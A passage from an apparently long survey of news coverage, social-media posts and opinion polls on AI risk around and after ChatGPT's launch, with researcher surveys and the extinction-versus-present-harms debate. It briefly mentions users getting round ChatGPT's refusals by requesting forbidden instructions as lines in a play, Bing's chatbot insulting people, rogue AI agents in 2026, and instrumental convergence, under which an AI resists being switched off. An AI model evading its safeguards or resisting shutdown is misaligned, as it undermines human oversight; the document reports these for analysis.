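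The disappointment was mostly with the AI of the time. Ninety per cent of the articles focused on the present, but 41 per cent also compared it with the future, and the great majority of their writers expected some improvement. Few seem to have expected the sudden change that came within months.

### Sources with something to sell

The newspapers' coverage differed most according to whom the reporters quoted. In 52 articles, every source had a stake in the AI product under discussion because they sold it or had built it, and 71 per cent of those articles stressed benefits. The figure was 46 per cent in the 115 articles that quoted such people alongside others, and 12 per cent in the 41 that quoted nobody with a stake. A university scientist describing her own invention counted as having a stake, which is sensible because she may be as attached to it as any salesman and may also need funding.

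The subject of a story may determine both its sources and its tone, so these figures don't prove that the sources caused the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, and one covering a wrongful arrest will call the victim's lawyer. Reporters could also depart from their sources' views. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38 per cent of those in the New York Times still stressed drawbacks, because the journalists added criticism of their own, compared with 7 per cent in the Wall Street Journal.

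Critics had much less space. Activists appeared in eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those eight stressed AI's drawbacks. Of the articles that quoted politicians or officials, 63 per cent were also critical. If the balance of AI news changed after ChatGPT, the cause could be that reporters changed their minds or simply that more politicians started talking about AI.

### Eighteen popular sites before and after

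To study what ordinary readers saw, Ryazanov and colleagues took a list of the world's 25 most visited English-language news sites and removed those that require a subscription, including the New York Times and the Washington Post. The remaining 18 included the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail, Forbes and the Times of India. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months on either side of 30 November 2022. They then extracted the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

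They then used frame semantics. A semantic frame is a template for a kind of situation, with slots for the people and things involved. The "Warning" frame, for example, has slots for the person who warns and the topic of the warning. In the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" signals the frame, "artists" fills the first slot, and the words after "warning" fill the second. Linguists have compiled a large database of frames called FrameNet, and a program trained on it labelled about 420,000 frames in the sentences on AI.

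Unlike a word count, this method can group different words that call up the same frame, so "risk", "harm" and "safe" may all count as talk of a risky situation. The slots also show what part AI plays in that situation. However, the researchers analysed only sentences that named AI. If one sentence introduced a chatbot and the next called it dangerous without naming it, they left out the second.

Ryazanov and colleagues picked out 19 frames connected with danger, including weapons, theft, fear and catastrophe. At least one of them appeared in 37.7 per cent of articles before ChatGPT's launch and 44.8 per cent afterwards. Part of that rise may have occurred because articles after the launch mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times on average compared with 8.8 before, which gave each article more chances to contain a danger frame. Danger frames as a share of all frames, a measure that avoids this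 problem, rose by about a quarter, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent.

Two frames account for about four-fifths of that rise. The share of "warning" frames tripled, and the share of "risky situation" frames almost doubled. Much of the increase was therefore in reports that someone had issued a warning or that AI carried risks. Talk of weapons and attacks hardly changed as a share of the whole. The pause letter probably contributed to the rise, since it came out about two months before the end of the period, but the extinction statement appeared on the second-to-last day and can hardly have affected the count.

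A sentence can mention AI and contain a danger word without presenting AI as the danger, as when it describes software that spots fraud. To find out what role AI played, two coders read 400 sentences that contained danger frames, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after. The first coder judged AI to be the source of danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The second coder's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. The share of sentences in which AI helped against some other danger fell from more than a quarter to about an eighth or a seventh. Both coders found a large shift in the same direction, which is stronger evidence of a change in tone than the vocabulary alone.

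The coders also sorted the dangers by type. Vague mentions, such as an unexplained reference to "the risks of AI", roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent of the sentences for one coder and from 16 to 30.5 per cent for the other. Mentions of crime and cheating also became more common, which makes sense because students and swindlers could easily use the new chatbots. Mentions of threats to humanity's survival rose from around 11 per cent of the sentences to around 17 per cent. But among sentences in which AI was the danger, their share fell from about a third to about a quarter, because mentions of other worries grew faster. The share of all articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system that can do most of what people can, stayed at about 1.9 per cent.

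The researchers found 190 candidate sentences with human-like descriptions of AI before ChatGPT's launch and 1,011 after it, but the share of such sentences fell from 3.2 to 2.3 per cent. In mid-2022, many sites ran articles about what an image generator "thinks" a celebrity would look like at 70. Such articles later became less common, while descriptions of AI as a speaker, such as "AI said", became more common. The two coders agreed on only 60 to 65 per cent of the candidate sentences. One, a computer scientist, tended to see technical terms, while the other, a social scientist, tended to see human qualities. The same difference appears in the wider debate over such words.

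### How much of the rise is volume

The abstract of "How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI" reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly averages in the body of the paper rise a little over sixfold, from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. The following calculation multiplies these averages by the share of AI articles that contain danger language to get the number of such articles per month.

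| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI per month | 132 | 842 | 6.4-fold |
| Share with danger language | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.2-fold |
| Articles with danger language per month | about 50 | about 377 | 7.6-fold |

The number of such articles rose from 50 to 377 a month mostly because the sites published more about AI overall. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, they would still have published about 317 a month, so the higher share accounts for only about 60. Someone who read the news at random in early 2023 would have seen far more talk of dangerous AI than before, but the change would have been less noticeable to someone who already read only articles about AI.

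Even so, the 1.2-fold figure probably understates the change in share, because it includes AI that catches criminals as well as AI that helps them. Danger frames became 1.25 times as common, and the portion of danger sentences in which AI was the threat grew 1.8-fold by one coder's count and 2.2-fold by the other's. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate that language presenting AI as a danger became 2.3 to 2.7 times as common within AI coverage. That change in share was substantial, though volume still contributed more.

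The volume figure also has a weakness, because Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google searches, which they acknowledge may favour recent pages. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, perhaps because Fox ignored AI until ChatGPT or because the search missed its older articles. The mix of sites changed too, as the five Indian sites went from very few articles to about ten times as many. If sites new to covering AI wrote about danger more or less often than those that had covered it all along, the overall share of articles about danger would change even if each site's own share stayed the same.

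### Why others found mostly favourable coverage

Xian, Li and colleagues, in *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, collected 24,827 English articles specifically about language models, published by 703 outlets from January 2018 to November 2023. They used a program to classify the tone of each article. It classified 66 per cent as neutral and 28 per cent as positive, which leaves about 6 per cent negative. That seems hard to reconcile with danger language in 45 per cent of articles.

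Both results can be right. If an article describes a new chatbot in nine cheerful sentences and mentions fraud in the tenth, a program that gives the whole article one label will mark it positive, while a count of articles containing language about danger will include it. A sober report that a minister wants stricter rules may be marked neutral, even if the minister's reasons are alarming.

The choice of outlets also affects the results. Xian and colleagues included 1,921 items from PR Newswire and 1,155 from Business Wire, two services that distribute companies' press releases. Together they make up about an eighth of the collection, and press releases rarely describe a company's own products as dangerous. The group of American local and specialised outlets, which includes both services, was the most positive, and American national newspapers were the least. This fits the earlier finding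 that articles are more positive about AI when they quote only its makers. A press release is the extreme case because the company issues it about itself.

The program was also trained on Twitter posts, where people tend to state their feelings openly. It classified about 74 per cent of test tweets correctly. News writers are usually more restrained, so the program may label as neutral many articles that a human reader would find worrying. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results less accurate.

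Corporate technological development was the most common subject, at 19 per cent of articles, followed by regulation and security at 16 per cent and business at 13 per cent. Articles on regulation and security had a noticeably less positive tone than those on the other main subjects. They made up the largest share of coverage in Canada, at 35 per cent, and in Britain, at 31 per cent, whereas in India 38 per cent of articles covered what companies were developing. A researcher who sampled mainly British newspapers would therefore find more concern about safety than one who sampled mainly Indian newspapers, even if both used the same rules.

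Technology websites show a similar pattern over a longer period. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles from ten sites, including Wired, The Verge and TechCrunch, up to July 2024. The sites published roughly 155 articles on AI a month between 2016 and ChatGPT's launch, and roughly 430 a month afterwards. The rise was less than threefold, as one might expect of sites that had covered AI for years. Positive language was generally more common than negative, but the share of both grew after 2022 as neutral language declined. Articles on regulation became more negative at the time of the launch.

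The monthly figures in that research are a reason for caution. Positive language made up 67 per cent of the average article in April 2024, and by July negative language made up more than half. Technology journalists probably didn't reverse their opinions in three months. The research uses the same family of Twitter-trained programs, and a few heavily covered events could easily change a single month's figures.

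### Which dangers the news covered

More talk of danger could mean more about extinction, unfair treatment or something else. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 articles from 27 countries, dating from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find and summarise the harms in each article. The model identified harms described in 16,312 articles (38 per cent), close to the share of articles with danger language on the popular sites.

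Half of the articles that reported harm covered what the researchers call societal risks, a broad group that includes lost jobs, economic disruption and political deception. A third covered legal matters and rights, chiefly privacy and discrimination. Risks to humanity's existence appeared in 7.2 per cent (less than 3 per cent of all articles on AI), and environmental harm in 1.9 per cent. Extinction therefore did not dominate AI coverage as a whole in these years, though it may have dominated prominent headlines.

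These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o was not very good at sorting the harms. Two of the researchers had labelled 1,060 harms by hand, and the model scored 0.60 against their labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which it identified at least 70 per cent of the relevant cases. Even in those categories it misclassified a fair number of harms, though many of its wrong choices were plausible.

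*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a later analysis by the same team, used broader categories and got more reliable labels, with a score of 0.90. It focused on six countries and filtered out press releases. In the United States, the leading category was socioeconomic and environmental risk, which appeared in 37 per cent of articles, followed by deliberate misuse at 31 per cent. The leading category covers inequality and jobs as well as AI's use of energy and water, so the 37 per cent doesn't show that journalists wrote a great deal about the environment. Environmental harm hardly appeared in the 27-country research, which gave it a separate category.

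Failures of AI systems themselves, which include both dangerous abilities and ordinary unreliability, appeared in 20 per cent of the American articles. Overreliance on AI got the least attention in all six countries. Each analysis pools almost three years of articles, so neither shows whether the relative attention each danger received changed after ChatGPT.

American right-wing and left-wing outlets sometimes reported different problems under the same category of danger. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 per cent of the articles from right-wing outlets and 25 per cent of those from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were unfair to conservatives, or that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police arrested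 after a facial recognition system wrongly identified her. The higher percentage for right-wing outlets therefore doesn't show that they cared more about racial bias.

Reports of AI systems failing differed in a similar way. Outlets on both sides published plenty about AI safety, but Allaham and colleagues found that those on the left tended to write about weak safeguards and unreliable answers, while those on the right gave more attention to catastrophe and loss of control. Across the 27 countries, too, existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of harm-related articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8 per cent of those from left-wing ones.

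### Who explained the technology

In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues examined ten German newspapers from November 2022 to the start of April 2024. They found 905 articles about AI that generates text, 0.11 per cent of everything the newspapers published. In these articles they counted 1,247 appearances by people whom journalists quoted. Business people accounted for 30.1 per cent of the appearances and scientists for 29.8 per cent. Elon Musk and Sam Altman appeared more than 30 times each, but most people appeared only once.

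The apparent balance between industry and science counts against the common complaint that companies dominate AI news, but it disappears when the experts are grouped by what they knew about. Lüders and colleagues distinguished between people who could build AI systems, people who studied how such systems work, and people who assessed their ethics and consequences. Builders made up 41 per cent of the experts, and four-fifths of them worked for AI or software companies. Those who assessed ethics and consequences made up 25 per cent, and about half of them were scientists. Those who studied how the systems work made up 20 per cent.

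A German reader who wanted to know what ChatGPT could do was therefore likely to hear from someone in the industry, while scientists often discussed what it might do to society. Independent accounts of the technology's abilities, which are also needed to judge its dangers, were harder to find. The coders' agreement on how to classify the experts was below 0.8, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

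In the first months, newspapers mostly quoted people who were using ChatGPT or feeling its effects. In April 2023, just after the pause letter, people who build AI rose to 35 per cent of those quoted and ethics experts to 18 per cent, while users and people affected fell to 15 per cent. This change didn't last, and by August business people made up half of those quoted, many of them speaking as users of the technology rather than experts on it.

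Politicians and officials accounted for only 12 per cent of the German quotations. But on the popular English-language sites, Ryazanov and colleagues found that words for leaders became about 1.7 times as common after the launch, which they interpreted as a sign that industry and government had both become more prominent. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because words for leaders include "chief executive" as well as "president". Altman's rise to fame could therefore have raised the count even if politicians were mentioned no more often.

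Politicians also wrote few of the opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion articles that were really about AI in leading newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. Three researchers classified each article by whether its main argument concerned a concrete near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk. From 2022 onwards, the writers put more emphasis on near-term risks, even though Max Tegmark, the Swedish physicist who initiated the pause letter, was by then a familiar voice in the national media.

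## What users posted and what polls found

Many of the people who tried ChatGPT in its first weeks wrote about it on Twitter, and early users wrote mostly about what it could do for them. Polls reached the much larger number of people who never posted. They show that Americans became much more worried about AI between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, but it is unclear how much of that worry was about how developers build and test their models.

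### The first month on Twitter

Viriya Taecharungroj (2023), in *What Can ChatGPT Do?*, analysed 233,914 English tweets from the month after the launch. That is too many to read, so Taecharungroj used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that looks for words that tend to occur together. The method treats each post as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with a probability for each one:

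P(word | post) = Σ P(word | topic) × P(topic | post)

The sum runs over all the topics. The software starts with only the words and adjusts both sets of probabilities until they fit the posts well. The researcher has to name the topics, for example by deciding that one with high probabilities for "Python", "bug" and "function" is about writing code.

The three general topics Taecharungroj found were news, technology and people's reactions. The tweets also described five uses of ChatGPT: creative writing, essay writing, writing prompts, writing code and answering questions. None of these eight topics is about safety, although a worried tweet could fall under reactions. In discussing the results, Taecharungroj also considers the future of jobs and the tension between progress and ethics.

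In *"I think this is the most disruptive technology"*, Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022) studied a smaller set of 10,732 tweets by early users. They also began with a topic model, but then they themselves examined the feeling expressed in each topic. Most early users were overwhelmingly positive, especially about software development and about using ChatGPT for fun and creative work. A limited share raised concerns such as misuse, mainly in education.

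Both results suggest that early users asked about ability far more than safety. But neither team set out to measure that split, and a topic model is poorly suited to measuring it. In ChatGPT's first days, some users posted tricks for getting round its refusals, such as asking for forbidden instructions as lines in a play. A topic model would probably group these tweets with creative writing because they share its vocabulary, even though they describe a failed safeguard.

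### Who posts

Tweets about ChatGPT come from people who use Twitter, have tried the chatbot, and think the result worth sharing. The last condition can badly distort a researcher's picture of what users think. Suppose that 1,000 people try ChatGPT, and 300 are delighted while 700 are unimpressed. If a fifth of the delighted people post about it and only one in 50 of the others do, there will be 60 delighted posts and 14 unimpressed ones. About 81 per cent of the posts will then be delighted, compared with 30 per cent of the users. Posts can also exaggerate how often a chatbot behaves badly, as they may have done when Bing's chatbot began insulting people, because an insult from a search engine is more worth sharing than an ordinary answer.

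Users who posted cheerfully may also have worried about AI. The tweets of December 2022 described what people had just tried, and few of them had a reason to mention extinction when sharing a poem. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about AI and human extinction. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Age may explain part of the gap, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned, and they probably used the tools more.

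### Pew's yearly question

Polls avoid some of these problems because the pollster, rather than the respondent, raises the subject. But few pollsters have asked the same question for long. Our World in Data, a research website, notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare and that most surveys are snapshots.

One of the exceptions comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Since 2021 it has asked adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The figures below come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The last four columns give the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

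| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

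Almost the whole rise happened between Pew's surveys in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and at the start of August 2023. The pause letter, the extinction statement and a sixfold increase in AI news on popular sites also came before the second survey, and two surveys can't separate the effects of these events.

The national figure then stayed between 50 and 52 per cent for three years, but opinion shifted within age groups. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. In 2023 the youngest adults were the least concerned group, and by 2026 more than half of them were more concerned than excited.

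Answers to Pew's question don't show what people are concerned about. Job loss was already one of the main reasons people gave in 2021. In 2026, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and among adults under 30 the figure rose from 61 to 73 per cent. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI may be worried because the models are so capable. The rise in concern in 2023 is therefore good evidence that the public's mood changed, but weaker evidence that people had started asking how companies test their models.

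Answers to other repeated questions have changed differently. Bentley University and the polling company Gallup ask every year whether AI does more harm than good. Semafor reports that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, when nearly four in ten adults said it does more harm, up from 31 per cent in 2025. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent over the same year, although Gallup (2026) found that it was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Pew found no such recovery in 2024 and 2025. Perhaps people can come to trust companies a little more without feeling happier about AI in their daily lives.

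In a US poll by Quinnipiac University in March 2026, 55 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up 11 points in a year according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac's own report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds that use of AI had grown while opinion of it had worsened. A slight majority also said that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

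### Asking about the end of humanity

On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the date on the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six per cent were concerned, including 19 per cent who were very concerned and 27 per cent who were somewhat concerned.

Critics suspected that the poll had led people towards this answer. The extinction question came just after a question about a pause in AI development and a mention of the "profound risks to society and humanity" in the open letter. To check, YouGov ran a second poll a few days later. It asked about extinction first, let people say that AI could not possibly cause it, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. The result was again 46 per cent, so the order of the questions seems to have made little difference.

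The AI figure is easier to interpret beside those for the other eight causes. Two-thirds of people were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, and the same share were concerned about a world war. Pandemics worried 53 per cent and climate change 52 per cent. AI came fifth, ahead of an act of God at 42 per cent, an asteroid at 37 per cent and an alien invasion at 25 per cent. Few people can have been seriously worried about an alien invasion, so much of the concern in such polls must be mild.

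Part of the difficulty is that people can mean different things by "concerned". One person may think AI is likely to end humanity, while another thinks this is very unlikely but would be dreadful. Naming a cause also seems to raise concern. When YouGov asked early in the second poll about the end of humanity from any cause, 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. More were concerned about AI in particular, and 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons. If people answered consistently, the general question would draw at least as much concern as any single cause, because it includes them all.

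Whether younger or older adults appear more worried about AI can depend on the question. In YouGov's poll of April 2023, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's survey that summer, 42 per cent of the youngest adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 61 per cent of the oldest.

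### Why 73 per cent is not a rise of 27 points

In September 2026, after a summer of warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac asked a question that sounds much like YouGov's. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The combined 73 per cent, compared with 46 per cent in April 2023, makes it look as if more than a quarter of Americans had changed their minds.

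YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, whereas Quinnipiac asked about systems that don't exist yet and could potentially threaten it. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely can easily agree to the second, just as someone who doubts their house will burn down can still be concerned that faulty wiring could potentially threaten it.

The answers to several such questions don't rise steadily over time. YouGov (2023) repeated its extinction question in November 2023, and MarketingProfs reports the result for late 2024. YouGov later asked about "a technology" instead of AI. The magazine The Argument asked voters whether extinction was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In another poll, from September 2026, respondents were asked how large the risk was (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy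 humanity*).

| Date | Question about | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI ending the human race | 46% concerned | YouGov |
| November 2023 | The same | 43% concerned | YouGov |
| Late 2024 | The same | 36% concerned | MarketingProfs |
| Early 2026 | "A technology" ending the human race | 41% concerned | YouGov |
| May to June 2026 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% think it likely | Jain |
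| September 2026 | AI destroying humanity | About two-thirds see at least a moderate risk | The Express Tribune |
| September 2026 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |

To measure a change, a pollster has to ask similar groups of people the same question on two dates. Only the first three rows meet that condition, and they show concern falling by ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024. YouGov later found that the share concerned about extinction had grown since March 2025, so concern, at least on this question, was rising again before the events of 2026.

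Some of the gap between YouGov's figures and Quinnipiac's may reflect a real change during 2026. But a question Quinnipiac asked in both March and September gives no sign of a large swing in general opinion that summer. In September, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, two points fewer than in March. People might have become more afraid for human survival without changing their view of daily life, but Quinnipiac hadn't reported asking about survival in the spring, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

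### How fast, and whether to stop

Polls about the speed of AI development usually find that most people think it is too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27 per cent thought the pace was about right.

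NORC draws its panel at random from the population, whereas YouGov recruits volunteers and selects and weights them to resemble the country. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a proportion p gives some answer, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 2,140 people and p at one half, this comes to 2.1 percentage points. Labow gives 2.9. Pollsters count some people's answers more heavily than others' to correct for groups that are hard to reach, which makes the result less certain. A margin of 2.9 points makes the poll about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people. The 64 per cent majority is far too large to be explained by an error of this size, but a change of two or three points from one poll to the next would mean very little.

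Most Americans already believed that AI was moving too fast before the rogue agents of that summer, so the autumn majority wasn't new. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported a share of 63 per cent in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in May.

In Pew's poll, 63 per cent of people said the pace was too fast, 19 per cent said it was about right, 2 per cent said it was too slow, and 16 per cent chose "not sure". In the AP-NORC poll, where the three answers about speed account for 99 per cent of people, 27 per cent said about right and 8 per cent said too slow. Many people with no firm view seem to choose one of those two answers when "not sure" isn't offered, though the polls also differed in date and wording. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's "too fast" share from 63 to 75 per cent, so an article could report either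 figure from the same interviews.

Support for a pause depends even more on the alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the pause letter, found that just under two-thirds of the Americans it surveyed supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Quinnipiac asked people which of four options for American AI companies came closest to their view. Only 30 per cent chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose slowing down. The other 23 per cent picked one of the remaining two options or gave no answer.

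These results are fairly consistent. Someone who wants slower development and is asked only about a pause will probably support it, since the other choice is to oppose it. If the choice is between stopping and slowing, the same person can pick slowing. The Future of Life Institute could truthfully say that most Americans support a pause, and an AI company could say that 70 per cent didn't choose to stop. The 77 per cent who chose stopping or slowing is a better guide to what people want than either claim.

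Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll in which 77 per cent wanted companies to take their time over AI and "get it right the first time", even if breakthroughs came later. The other 23 per cent wanted it quickly, even if that meant mistakes. Respondents could not say that development was already going at the right speed, as about a quarter of adults did in the AP-NORC poll. The phrase "get it right" also makes going slowly sound like careful work.

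YouGov had tested wording more formally in April 2023. It randomly divided its 1,000 respondents into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The first group heard no arguments, the second heard that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and the third also heard what the letter's critics said. Support was 57, 61 and 60 per cent respectively. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least in these versions.

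The groups were too small to support a much stronger conclusion. Each had about 333 people, so each percentage has a margin of error of around 5 points, and the difference between two of them has a margin of more than 7. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of four or five points. A few days earlier, the first YouGov poll had used the same wording shown to the second group and found 69 per cent support, 8 points higher than in that group. That gap is larger than the differences the experiment found. The earlier poll was closer to the letter's publication and asked different questions beforehand, and either difference could have raised support.

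### What else people wanted in autumn 2026

Americans agreed more about rules for AI than about how fast it should develop. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Because the question included a drawback, the result is stronger evidence of support than agreement that safety is good. But slower development was the only drawback given, and the majority who already thought AI was moving too fast may not have seen it as one. Ninety-one per cent also thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI.

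This is the closest the polls come to covering safety in the sense of how people build, test and oversee a model. Most people apparently didn't want companies to do the checking alone. Seventy-four per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 per cent trusted them a lot.

When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published two weeks earlier, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. These findings are compatible, since someone can worry about both dangers and consider one worse. CBS also found that the public was optimistic about scientific advances, worried about jobs, and wanted to slow AI's development without stopping it.

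In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, which again suggests that ordinary economic worries were as strong as the more dramatic ones. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control but differed over speed. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The gap was much smaller in YouGov's poll at the end of May, at 71 and 66 per cent. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, when President Trump opposed a slowdown, or the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of Republicans. A YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September also suggests a real partisan divide. *Many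 Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

### Worried, but about other things

People can worry about AI without thinking about it often. The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters on whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and which two political issues mattered most to them. Twenty-seven per cent thought extinction likely, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain found that 25 per cent of voters thought humanity could go extinct but didn't rank AI among their top two issues.

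By subtraction, only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and put AI near the top of their list. About 7 per cent of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with 6 per cent of all voters. People who expected AI to end humanity were therefore hardly more likely than voters overall to treat it as a leading political issue, which is strange if they meant the answer literally. Some may have thought extinction was centuries away, or doubted that politicians could prevent it. Others probably gave a quick answer to a question they had never considered.

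The 6 per cent figure may matter more than the 27 per cent figure in judging whether attention moved to safety. Most polls on AI measure reactions to a danger that the pollster brings up. They can't show how often people would have thought of it unprompted, which is closer to what attention means.

### What researchers expected

Researchers who build AI systems know more than the public about how they work, but their answers also depend on the question. The largest surveys of these researchers come from AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI. It surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, whose respondents had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

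One group of AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group, asked about the same outcomes resulting from humans' inability to control the systems, gave a median of 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. The researchers made the same kind of error as the members of the public who were more concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about humanity ending.

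Wording had a much larger effect on their forecasts of ability. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Quoting only one of them can make AI researchers sound impatient or sceptical.

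The comparison of 2022 with 2023 is more reliable because the wording stayed the same. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and the forecast for machines that could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probability of extinction stayed at 5 per cent. The two groups of respondents were not identical, though, and only about 15 per cent of those invited in 2023 took part.

Answers also varied widely around the median. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more, while 68 per cent thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Many evidently held both views, since a person can think a good outcome more likely and still see a serious risk of disaster.

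Severin Field (2025) looked for the sources of this disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) One group of experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Seventy-eight per cent of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

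Many did not know the ideas behind those fears. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because these help with almost any goal. Staying switched on is the usual example, since a system that is switched off can't finish its task. Someone who doesn't know the argument may well think that a machine would resist being switched off only if its designers had made survival one of its goals.

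The experts who worried least also knew these concepts least, and Field suggests that explaining them would be a good place to start. That may be right, but researchers who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject than those who consider it far-fetched. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the worry or the knowledge came first.

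## Experiments on whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Several prominent critics argued in 2023 that talk of AI ending humanity draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Researchers can test at least part of this claim because it is about cause and effect. The experiments so far have involved members of the public, whereas many of the critics were more worried about the effect on legislators and companies.

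### The argument and who made it

In 2023, the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Nature's editors suggested that fear of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial at length in a reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Two weeks before the extinction statement appeared, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had asked people to concentrate on today's problems. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed some of those problems in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and management software that cheats workers of their wages.

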